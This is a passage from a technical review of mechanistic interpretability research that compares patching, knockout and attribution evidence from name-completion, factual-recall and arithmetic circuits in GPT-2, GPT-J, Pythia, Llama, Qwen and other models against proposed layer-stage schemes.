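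The previous-token heads attend to the previous token, as a detokenizing head would, but every name, place and object in the prompts is a single token, so the heads have no word pieces to join. So, strictly speaking, this circuit has no detokenization step.

No stage fits the S-inhibition heads. To find out what these heads carry, Wang and colleagues patched in their outputs from altered sentences, in which either the position of the first "John" or the identity of the repeated name pointed the wrong way. A simple sum approximated the resulting logit differences, with a mean error of 7% of the original value:

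$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 when the position signal is the original one and −1 when it is reversed. $S_{\text{tok}}$ works the same way for the name, and is 0 when the name is unrelated. The S-inhibition heads mostly carry a pointer to a place in the sentence, which is hardly a feature of meaning and doesn't favour any next token by itself. The four-stage scheme has no stage for moving information to the last position, a step that takes up layers 7 and 8 in this circuit.

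The step also fits poorly with the three-stage scheme of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, which would put these layers in the compression phase, where heads supposedly move little information between positions. The four S-inhibition heads place an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". Mixing can be low on average even when a few heads move the information the task needs.

The negative name movers sit where residual sharpening should be, and they suppress predictions as that stage requires, but here they suppress the right answer. Removing both from the circuit raises the logit difference from about 3.10 to 4.07. *Copy Suppression* (2023) finds that one of them, head 7 of layer 10, has one main role across all of the model's training text: when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the context, the head pushes that prediction down. This behavior explains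 76.9% of the head's effect and improves the model's calibration overall. The stage's newer name, residual calibration, therefore fits the head better than the older one, because on these prompts the head makes a correct prediction less confident.

The circuit passes the order test, with feature-building before prediction and prediction before suppression, but this is weak evidence because it could hardly work in any other order. Induction heads depend on what previous-token heads have written, S-inhibition heads on the repeat signal, name movers on the S-inhibition heads, and negative heads on an existing prediction to suppress. Only the duplicate-token and previous-token heads at the start could have come in either order, since they work on separate branches. Their layers interleave (0, 2, 3, 4), and repeat detection, a form of feature engineering, starts before any copying from the neighbouring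 token.

The task doesn't require such a long chain. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), a model with one layer, two heads and no MLPs perfectly solved a symbolic version made of rigid six-token sequences. It is still unclear how complicated the text must become before a model needs several steps. Within a trained language model, the chain does appear to be stable. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked its three main levels over training checkpoints and found that known heads accounted for a roughly constant share of the work at each level.

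Most of the circuit passes the depth test. The clear exceptions are one previous-token head at depth 0.42, if it counts as detokenization at all, and the two duplicate-token heads in layer 0, which are 0.12 too early for feature engineering. The second exception is small, but it conflicts with Lad and colleagues' treatment of the first layer as a function of the current token only. Path patching shows that a layer-0 head at the second "John" brings in information from the first, and that later heads use it.

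There is also some doubt about when prediction starts. Prediction ensembling should begin at a relative depth of around 0.5, but no head in the circuit strongly favours "Mary" over "John" before 0.83. Both can be true, because logit difference is unaffected by anything that raises the logits of both names equally. The model may promote names in general by half depth and favour "Mary" only much later.

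### The same circuit in a deeper model

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same steps in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. (They were mainly interested in whether another task reuses the circuit.)

| Step | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.50–0.58 | 0.29–0.42 |
| S-inhibition | 0.67–0.75 | 0.54–0.58 |
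| Name mover | 0.83–0.92 | 0.63–0.83 |
| Negative name mover | 0.92–1.00 | 0.83 |

The steps occur in the same order in both models, but each happens at an earlier relative depth in the larger one. At a relative depth of about 0.55, the larger model is moving the signal to the last position while the smaller one is still detecting the repeat. Both fit the four-stage scheme, but only because prediction ensembling covers 40% of the network, so a name mover can start at 0.63 or 0.83 and still fall within that stage. Fitting the scheme is therefore weak evidence for a universal sequence, since the scheme tolerates a shift of 0.2 in the same circuit between two models of one family.

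One step also changes function. In GPT-2 medium, the negative head attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John", which favors the correct answer. Merullo and colleagues found that this head contributes more to the logit difference than any other. Two circuits can therefore have a step with the same name in roughly the same place but with opposite effects on the answer.

### What would refute each reading of "universal"

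On the strictest reading, all tasks share the same stage boundaries. Two tasks in the same model that need the same kind of step but perform it at clearly different depths would be enough to refute this. Interventions would have to establish the step's function, and the gap in depth would have to exceed the method's error, which can be large, as the differing lists of name movers show. Few people may hold this reading, since Lad and colleagues call their boundaries approximate.

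A weaker version of the claim is that the stages occur in the same order but not necessarily at the same depths. It is much harder to refute, because some steps depend on others, which fixes most of the order in advance. A counterexample would be a circuit that writes a prediction and then builds new features from it before it reaches the answer. Only steps that could have occurred in either order can support this version, and the name-completion circuit has just one such pair, which does not follow the scheme. Defenders of the weaker version also need to decide whether a missing stage, such as detokenization here, or an extra step, such as S-inhibition, counts against it.

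On the last reading, which Lad and colleagues leave room for, the stages are averages over many tokens, and no single task has to follow them. No single circuit can refute this reading, but a collection could. If researchers first labelled the steps of circuits from many tasks by function, and then found one step in each stage far more often than the 9% expected by chance, the stages would describe individual tasks after all. Two independent matches would happen by chance about 0.9% of the time. And if researchers repeated the whole-model measurements on many separate tasks and the average showed no stages, the scheme would fail even as a summary.

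## Patching evidence from factual recall

Factual recall requires a model to get the answer from its weights, whereas in name completion it only has to copy the right word from the prompt. To continue "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model must combine the subject (Beats Music) and the relation (who owns it) with something it learned in training.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) do this. They took prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of short factual statements, and kept only those that the model completed correctly, about 1,200 for each model. In their account, recall has three steps:

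1. Subject enrichment: at "Music", the subject's last token, early MLP layers write many facts about the subject into the residual stream.
2. Relation transfer: attention brings information about "is owned" to the last token position, "by".
3. Attribute extraction: attention heads in later layers read the enriched stream at "Music" and write "Apple" at "by".

### One prompt, three steps

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" uses attention knockout to find when each kind of information reaches the last position. The experiment blocks attention from that position to chosen tokens in a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J), moves the window through the network, and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. Blocking the subject tokens had the largest effect in the middle and upper layers, where the probability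 fell by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the peak in earlier layers. The subject peak stayed in the same range of layers whether the subject came before or after the relation.

The sizes of these falls are less reliable than their order. Blocking attention to the first token of a prompt worsens these models' predictions whatever that token is, and in "Beats Music is owned by" the subject comes first. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, both peaks remained, but the largest fall from blocking the subject was 40%. In GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation across layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to under 5%.

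For the enrichment step, they applied the logit lens at the subject's last token, took the 50 highest-scoring words, and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This "attributes rate" rose through the network to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions in the intermediate and upper layers. For Beats Music, one of the strongest contributions from an individual MLP neuron in layer 20 (relative depth about 0.42) favours words such as "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "cloud". Setting the MLP outputs of ten consecutive early layers to zero at this token cut the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

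An extraction event occurs when the top-scoring word in an attention or MLP layer's output at the last position is also the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, 68.2% of prompts had at least one such event in an attention layer and 31.3% had one in an MLP layer (76.7% and 41% in GPT-J). Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure for GPT-2 XL to 30.2%. The heads do more than pass on the subject's top-scoring word, since at extraction events the answer ranked on average about 1,000th in the lens reading of the subject's stream but first in the attention output. In 30.2% of the events, the weights of at least one head directly map one of the subject's tokens to the answer. About 150 heads hold such mappings, mostly in layers 24 to 45 (a relative depth of roughly 0.50 to 0.94).

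To test whether extraction needs enrichment, Geva and colleagues gave the later attention layers an earlier copy of the subject's residual stream, taken from the embeddings or from layer 1, 5, 10 or 20, and left the rest of the computation unchanged. The extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Earlier copies of the other tokens reduced it less, which suggests that the representations of those tokens are ready in early layers. The fall is good evidence that later heads depend on what earlier layers wrote at the subject, but part of it probably occurs because late heads rarely receive raw embeddings and may fail to read them even if no facts are missing. The first layer alone made a large difference at every position, and for the non-subject tokens it raised the extraction rate from 0.05 to 0.59. Results with copies from layers 5 and 10 are therefore better evidence for enrichment than results with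 copies from the embeddings.

### Causal tracing and the mid-layer peak

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea that MLPs recall facts at the subject's last token. Its method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching in which the corrupted run uses the same prompt but adds random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.

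Restoring the clean residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 (relative depth 0.33) recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, but restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at the subject's last token recovered 6.6 points, with the peak centred on layer 17 (0.38). Restoring ten layers of attention outputs at the same token recovered only 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the prompt's last token, with a peak centred on layer 32 (0.69).

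In a second experiment, Meng and colleagues tested whether the MLPs process the restored stream. They again restored the stream at one layer, but froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. So the answer depends on what the MLPs in between compute. They proposed that each middle MLP layer adds some of the facts, and that attention later copies the sum to the last position. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, which implies a range of layers rather than a particular one.

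The peak depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, replacing the subject with a similar one (the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, for example) instead of adding noise. With noise they found the clear peak, near layer 16 (0.35). With replaced subjects it no longer stood out, and across window sizes the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal text, though they do not call the noise results illusory. A simpler reason may be that patching cannot detect what the two prompts share. MLPs that supply general knowledge about landmarks would show an effect with noise, but not when one landmark replaces another.

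Restoring several layers together also exaggerates the peak. In one comparison using noise, the joint effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects, depending on the window. The importance of the subject's last token also depends on the metric. With replaced subjects, the total effect at that token was 4.33 times that of the middle subject tokens measured by probability, but 1.22 times measured by logit difference. With noise and logit difference, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect.

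Evidence that does not rely on noise also supports the claim that the subject's last token matters. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to all subject tokens except one. In GPT-2 XL, the prediction usually survived if the spared token was the subject's last one, and otherwise typically lost 50–100% of its probability. There are exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", for which Meng and colleagues show that the decisive token is "Windows". Still, the claim that the subject's last token matters is better supported than the claim that its MLPs peak at a relative depth of 0.35.

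### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues supported their account by editing the model with ROME, a method that alters the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer about a subject, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. Averaged over many facts, edits generalized best to rephrased prompts when they targeted the 18th layer (relative depth 0.38), close to the causal tracing peak.

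Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and then edited each one at several different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect. They measured success by how far the edit moved the probability of the new answer towards 1, and asked how much of the variation in success each factor explained:

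| Predictor of edit success | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the edited layer is known, the tracing result adds almost nothing to predictions of edit success. ROME moved the probability 99% of the way at layer 6 (0.21) and more than 96% of the way at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noisy subject, which is the closest match to causal tracing. Across these variants and several editing methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in edit success.

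They think tracing shows where a running model carries information about a fact, not where a change to the weights would alter the answer, so they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. They hypothesize that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. This surprised them because they assumed that reordering layers badly damages a transformer. The layer-swap experiments by Lad and colleagues make it less surprising, at least for neighbouring middle layers.

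So a successful edit at a certain depth doesn't show that recall happens there, and the evidence for depth has to come from patches and knockouts. By that evidence, recall depth varies widely between facts, even within one model. People usually edit layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J (0.14–0.32 of its depth), but Hase and colleagues traced many facts to layers 1 to 3 (0.04–0.11) or 16 to 20 (0.57–0.71). They scored each layer by its largest effect at any token, so some of the late peaks may come from tokens outside the subject. Even so, an average peak hides a good deal of variation between prompts that ask for the same kind of thing.

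### Answers that add up

In the three-step account, the last position already knows which fact is wanted when it reads the subject, and the heads pull out that fact. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that many heads are less selective. They worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers, and a small set of handwritten prompts. Their method, direct logit attribution, relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Leaving out normalisation, the logit of a word $v$ is the sum of what every component $c$ contributes to it:

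$$\mathrm{logit}(v) = \sum_c w_v \cdot o_c$$

Here $o_c$ is the output of component $c$ at the last position and $w_v$ is the row of $W_U$ for word $v$. A head's output is in turn a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so its contribution splits further:

$$w_v \cdot o_h = \sum_s a_{h,s}\,\big(w_v \cdot M_h x_s\big)$$

where $a_{h,s}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to token $s$, $x_s$ is the stream at that token, and $M_h$ is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. This makes it possible to ask how much of a head's push towards "Apple" comes from "Beats Music" and how much from "is owned by".

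Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if the subject tokens contribute on average more than ten times as much to the right answer as the relation tokens do. They call it a relation head if the ratio is reversed, and a mixed head otherwise. The MLPs at the last position are a fourth source of evidence for the answer. The invented numbers below show how the four sources could combine for "Beats Music is owned by".

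| Source | "Apple" | "headphones" | "Google" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Mixed heads | +2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| MLPs at the last position | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | 6.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The subject heads do not separate "Apple" from "headphones", and the relation heads and MLPs do not separate it from "Google". Their summed output clearly favors "Apple", because it is the only word that fits both the subject and the relation.

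The most telling evidence is that subject heads raise attributes the prompt does not ask for. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some subject head still raises "basketball" significantly. Head 17 in layer 22 (0.72) extracts "basketball" but no other sport. Relation heads do the opposite. On questions about capital cities, the same heads raise many cities by nearly the same amounts whichever country the prompt names. Patching the most important of these heads with activations from other prompts did not reduce average performance, as expected if they ignore the subject. This evidence is limited because direct logit attribution captures only what a component adds to the logits itself and misses its effects through later components. Preliminary results also suggest that relation heads in larger models do take some account of the subject.

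The additive account still includes subject enrichment, because subject heads read facts that earlier layers wrote. It differs from the account in which the model first enriches the subject and then extracts the one fact it needs. Relation information both guides extraction and directly raises the scores of a set of plausible answers, and it can do so whether or not the subject has been enriched yet. Extraction then consists of several contributions made in parallel.

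This may also explain some gaps in the other results. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction event only when an attention layer's output favoured the right answer above every other word. A layer that promotes twenty countries, including the right one, would not count, which may partly explain why nearly a third of the prompts had no event in any attention layer. Zhang and Nanda could not have detected relation heads by swapping the subject, because both prompts have the same relation.

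### Different model families use different components

GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia are fairly old designs. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 correctly recalled facts per model. The DeepSeek models are distillations, meaning Qwen or LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its own R1 model. All measurements below are at the subject's last token.

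The first experiment used causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP outputs recovered the most probability, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek distillation, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, concentrated around the fourth of 28 layers (a relative depth of roughly 0.15).

Next, they restored the stream but kept one type of component corrupted in the layers where its effect was most concentrated. The table gives the share of the patching effect that this removed.

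| Model | Layers | Attention kept corrupted | MLPs kept corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on MLPs as heavily as LLaMA does, and attention hardly matters. Choe and colleagues argue that the test understates attention, because information can take other routes when one is cut. They therefore ran knockouts, setting attention or MLP outputs to zero in five consecutive layers and counting how many of the 50 top-scoring words still suited the subject, with close synonyms treated as matches. Blocking early MLPs caused a large drop in this count in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Qwen and its distillation, blocking early attention also caused a large drop.

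They conclude that recall in Qwen depends more on attention than on MLPs, which seems too strong. Alternative routes could explain the low attention figures in the table, but not why the MLP figures are above 80%. The results fit better with both early attention and early MLPs mattering in Qwen, which is also how they describe the Qwen family when they discuss the tracing results for all its sizes.

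One possible explanation for the difference between the families is that early attention in Qwen just joins the pieces of multi-token names. Choe and colleagues tested this by repeating the tracing on 100 prompts with single-token subjects, and the difference remained. This is a good control because the noise then affects only the subject token's vector, and that token cannot attend to later tokens. Whatever a clean attention output restores must therefore depend on the token itself, not on joining pieces.

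The split between families has exceptions. GPT-2 Large also relies on early attention. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, tracing showed no clear role for attention at this token, but the knockout did. One 7B distillation of Qwen gave inconsistent results. Meng and colleagues had already noticed stronger early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL, and suggested that networks with fewer layers must gather the subject's name more quickly. But GPT-2 small and medium, with 12 and 24 layers, do not show this stronger early attention. Choe and colleagues also compared MLP width, number of heads, type of attention, tokenizer and vocabulary size, and none of these separated the two groups. The distillations mostly resemble the models they were built from, so the pattern probably comes from the original design and training.

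Early attention in Qwen could do the same kind of work as early MLPs in GPT-2 XL. The four-stage scheme would then still describe function, but it wouldn't predict which components to look at. The timing is a bigger problem for the scheme, because if attention at a relative depth of 0.15 is adding facts about a subject, feature engineering has started in layers that the scheme assigns to detokenization.

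### Function, depth and order

The table applies the three tests from the name-completion circuit to recall in GPT-2 XL.

| Step | Token position | Relative depth | Stage by depth | Stage by function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject enrichment | Subject's last token | From the first layers, with a traced peak at 0.33–0.38 | Detokenization, then feature engineering | Feature engineering |
| Relation transfer | Last | Early layers, before the subject peak | Detokenization or feature engineering | None |
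| Attribute extraction | Last | About 0.50–0.94, with a traced peak at 0.69 | Prediction ensembling | Prediction ensembling, loosely |

Enrichment fits its stage well in function, since adding "Apple" and "iPod" to the stream at "Music" computes properties of a token from its context. Extraction fits prediction ensembling better under the additive account, in which several weak contributions add up to a prediction, than under the original one. The fit is only partial, as it was for the name movers, because attention heads do much of the extraction and also bring in information from another position. Relation transfer matches no stage, like the S-inhibition heads in name completion. None of these experiments isolated a step that resembles residual sharpening.

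Extraction occurs at the depth the scheme predicts, and so does the traced peak of enrichment, although the results of Zhang and Nanda cast doubt on that peak. But enrichment starts earlier than predicted. Geva and colleagues list a neuron in layer 1 (0.02) that already favours words such as "aircraft" and "rockets" for the subject United Launch Alliance, well outside the 0.1 margin around the predicted start of 0.2. One hand-picked example is weak evidence, but the large damage from zeroing early MLPs also suggests an early start. Like the S-inhibition step, extraction conflicts with the three-stage scheme of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, because the traced attention peak at 0.69 falls in the compression phase. All these prompts are in English and ask for one fact, and recall may start at other depths in other languages or when a question chains two facts together.

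The circuit follows the predicted order, but enrichment has to come before extraction, so that part of the match is weak evidence for the scheme. The position of the relation is less constrained. Geva and colleagues found that the relation arrived first in both models, which is a real regularity because a model that only had to add up separate contributions could bring it in before, during or after the subject. The four-stage scheme did not predict this because it has no stage for bringing in the relation.

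## Patching evidence from arithmetic

In factual recall, MLPs first add facts at the subject's token, and attention then carries the answer to the end of the prompt. Addition doesn't require that order. In "25 + 7 =", attention at the "7" token can access "25", so a model could add the numbers there and move 32 to the last position. It could also move both numbers to the last position and add them there. Patching studies of arithmetic mostly find the second arrangement, in which the model moves the operands before it computes the result.

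### Separating the operands from the result

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, worked mainly with GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They asked it questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" after two worked examples of the same operation. They patched one attention or MLP output at one token position between questions with different operands, and measured how far the answer moved. Their score is the indirect effect (IE):

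$$\mathrm{IE} = \tfrac12\left(\frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)} - 1\right) + \tfrac12\left(\frac{P(r')}{P^*(r')} - 1\right)$$

Here $r$ is the correct answer to the question that supplied the activation, $r'$ is the correct answer to the question that received it, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the model's probabilities before and after the patch. If a patch raises the probability of $r$ from 1% to 3% and lowers that of $r'$ from 60% to 40%, the score is ½ × (3 − 1) + ½ × (1.5 − 1) = 1.25.

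The effect was large for the first layer's MLP at the operand tokens, for attention at the last position in layers 11 to 18 (a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.65), and for MLPs at the last position around layer 20 (about 0.7). The effect at the operand tokens is expected, because only those tokens differ between the two questions. Changing the operator instead of the operands gave a similar pattern.

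These scores alone don't show whether the late MLPs compute the sum or only pass on the operands. Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that have the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that carries an operand still affects the answer, because replacing 14 with 25 in the second question gives 25 + 18 = 43, but patching one that carries the result has no effect, because both results are 32.

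When the two prompts had the same result, the late MLPs lost most of their effect, while the operand tokens and the attention layers kept theirs. The table gives the relative importance of the last-position MLPs in the second half of each network, which is their share of log(IE + 1) summed over all MLPs.

| Model | Operands | Share, different results | Share, same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 40.2% | 4.4% |
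| GPT-J, numbers as words | 2 | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2 | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 2 | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on arithmetic) | 2 | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 3 | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned | 3 | 24.7% | 13.6% |

Part of the drop probably comes from the formula. When $r$ and $r'$ are the same number, the two halves of the score nearly cancel and leave $(P^*-P)^2/(2PP^*)$. A patch that lowers the answer's probability from 60% to 40% then scores 0.08, although the same fall contributed 0.25 in the example above. Comparing shares removes the overall shrinkage, but squaring still gives extra weight to the components with the largest effects, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable.

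Another finding does not depend on the scale of the score. In GPT-J, the last-position MLPs with the largest effect were in layers 19 and 20 when the two prompts had different answers, but in layers 14 to 18 when the answers were the same. The attention effect peaked at layer 13 in both cases. So the MLPs just past half depth seem to work on the operands, and those at about 0.7 of the depth seem to write the result.

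On three-operand questions, this late site appears as the model learns the task. Before fine-tuning, the only notable MLP effect at the last position in Pythia 2.8B was in the last layer. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to about 40%, and the effect in the middle-to-late MLPs appeared. The share of the effect that remains under the same-result control also doubled, so part of the new site seems to process operands.

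Stolfo and colleagues ran the same measurement in GPT-J on two other tasks. For questions that only require copying a number from the prompt ("Paul has 4 pens and 7 apples. How many pens does Paul have?"), the late MLPs' share was 8.7%. For factual questions it was 4.2%, and the main effect was in early layers at the subject's tokens, as in the recall studies.

They also compared the 400 most influential of the 4,096 output dimensions of layer 19's MLP. Sums written in digits and sums written in words shared 50% of these dimensions, sums and number copying shared 22–23%, and sums and facts shared 9–10%, which is the overlap expected by chance. One layer can therefore serve several tasks through different parts of its MLP.

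### The layer where operands arrive

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) located operand routing in four newer models. They used prompts with one worked example, such as "157 + 431 = 588; 347 + 231 =", and patched the output of each attention and MLP layer at the last position. The two prompts in each pair shared one operand and differed in every digit of the other. This avoids the AND-gate problem, because a single attention layer can carry the whole difference between the prompts. Patching some attention layers sharply raised the probability of the other prompt's answer, and they took these layers to be where the operand arrives.

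| Model | Layers | Operation | First operand arrives | Second operand arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 32 | Addition | 16 (0.53) | 15 (0.50) |
| LLaMA3-8B | 32 | Subtraction | 16 (0.53) | 15 (0.50) |
| LLaMA3-70B | 80 | Addition | 39 (0.50) | 39 (0.50) |
| LLaMA3-70B | 80 | Subtraction | 39 (0.50) | 39 (0.50) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | Addition | 17 (0.56) | 17 (0.56) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | Subtraction | 19 (0.63) | 17 (0.56) |
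| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | Addition | 28 (0.69) | 28 (0.69) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | Subtraction | 28 (0.69), minimal effect | 28 (0.69) |

The depths for addition and subtraction match in every model except OLMo, where they are two layers apart. That gap is 0.06 of OLMo's depth, which is too small to count as a different depth. Llama 70B routes its operands 23 or 24 layers later than Llama 8B, but at nearly the same relative depth. Joining word pieces, by contrast, took the Pythia models a fixed number of layers. Two Llama models are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that some steps scale with model depth while others don't.

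Gemma is the outlier, and its task is different. It splits numbers into single digits, so it reads three tokens per operand and has to produce only "5" after "347 + 231 =", while the other three models must produce "578" as one token. Because only Gemma splits numbers this way, we cannot tell whether the later arrival comes from the tokenizer or from something else about the model.

### Adding digit by digit

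Baeumel and colleagues also studied how the MLPs after the arrival layer compute the result, by looking for neurons that respond to one digit position. For example, a neuron that behaves similarly on 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 may be handling the units, since all three sums have 7 + 1 in that position. They measured this with the Fisher score, which divides the variation in a neuron's activity between digit pairs by the variation within one pair. They then grouped neurons scoring above a threshold into units, tens and hundreds circuits.

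They then swapped one circuit's activations between prompts, across layers 15 to 24 of LLaMA3-8B (relative depth 0.50 to 0.78). For example, given 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773, moving the units circuit's activations from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 578 to 573. The table shows how often the swap produced exactly the intended number in additions where the second operand differed.

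| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

When a swap raised the probability of another answer, the intended number usually gained most, so the circuits are fairly specific. However, these rates come from whichever threshold worked best for each circuit, and the circuits are large. In LLaMA3-8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers belonged to one of the three circuits. Extending the swap to layer 28 made no significant difference, which suggests that the digits are determined by a relative depth of about 0.78.

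The three circuits work in the same layers, so the model does not go from units to hundreds as a person would on paper. Carrying seems to happen elsewhere. When the inserted units circuit came from a sum with a carry, the model mostly kept the old tens digit (572) instead of raising it (582).

Addition and subtraction use the same layers but mostly different neurons. Among the 100 highest-scoring neurons per layer, the overlap averaged 19% for the units digit, 9.2% for tens and 19.8% for hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues call the two sets largely distinct. However, chance overlap would be below 1% in layers with about 14,000 MLP neurons, so the operations do share some neurons.

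### How long the early layers can wait

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tried to find the least computation that still solves a sum. They started with Llama-3-8B and prompts of the form A + B + C, with operands from 0 to 100, and removed parts of the model in three steps.

1. They made the early layers wait. After the first $W$ layers, they replaced the stream at every token with an average over many prompts that have the same token in the same place but different operands elsewhere. They call this context-aware mean ablation:

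$$\tilde{x}_{W,t} = \mathbb{E}_{p'\,:\,p'_t = p_t}\big[x_{W,t}(p')\big]$$

2. They restricted attention in the remaining layers. Every token could attend only to itself and to the marker that begins the text, except the last token, which could still attend to everything.
3. They also closed the last token's access to the other tokens after a few transfer layers, so that it had to finish the sum from what it had already received.

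In "12 + 30 + 5 =", the average at "30" keeps everything the model computes about 30 as the second operand, but nothing about 12. The average at "=" keeps only the fact that it follows a sum of three numbers.

Mamidanna and colleagues measured faithfulness, the share of prompts the full model answers correctly that the reduced model also gets right. Faithfulness stayed high with 15 waiting layers (0 to 14) and collapsed when layer 15 became a waiting layer too. Restricting the other tokens did not lower faithfulness. The last token needed access to the others only in layers 15 and 16, at relative depths of 0.50 and 0.53. The resulting subgraph, which they call All-for-One, reached a faithfulness of 0.995 on A + B + C.

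Very few attention heads do the transfer. The subgraph kept 95.5% accuracy on A + B + C with only five of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16. Head 21 of layer 16 attends to the first operand, head 13 of layer 15 to the second, and head 3 of layer 15 to the third. Baeumel and colleagues also found that the second operand arrives in layer 15 and the first in layer 16. In the full model, removing the other 59 heads in these two layers left accuracy at 98.8%.

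### Where the subgraph fails

The same subgraph, found on A + B + C, performs unevenly on other operations.

| Task | Llama-3-8B: full-model accuracy | Llama-3-8B: faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: full-model accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.974 |
| A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
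| A − B − C | 0.748 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| A + B | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.953 | 0.771 |
| A − B | 0.899 | 0.987 | 0.518 | 0.889 |
| A × B | 0.937 | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.503 |
| A ÷ B | 0.966 | 0.887 | 0.814 | 0.779 |

The subgraph probably scores low on A − B + C in Llama-3-8B because the full model itself gets under 30% of these prompts right. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model has no consistent way of solving them. In Llama-3.1-8B, which does solve them, the subgraph also works.

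Multiplication is a more serious exception. Llama-3-8B answers 94% of the products correctly, but the subgraph gets 29% of those wrong. Some products must therefore need input-specific computation in the first 15 layers, attention after layer 16, or computation at other tokens. These possibilities can't be distinguished using a faithfulness score.

The subgraph's score also depends on wording. In Llama-3-8B, it scores 0.854 on "A+B=" but 1.000 on "The sum of A and B is". On short word problems ("John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have") and lines of Python, it scores at most 0.020, although the full model gets at least 99% right. The sums in these prompts are no harder, so the difference must come from working out which numbers to combine and how.

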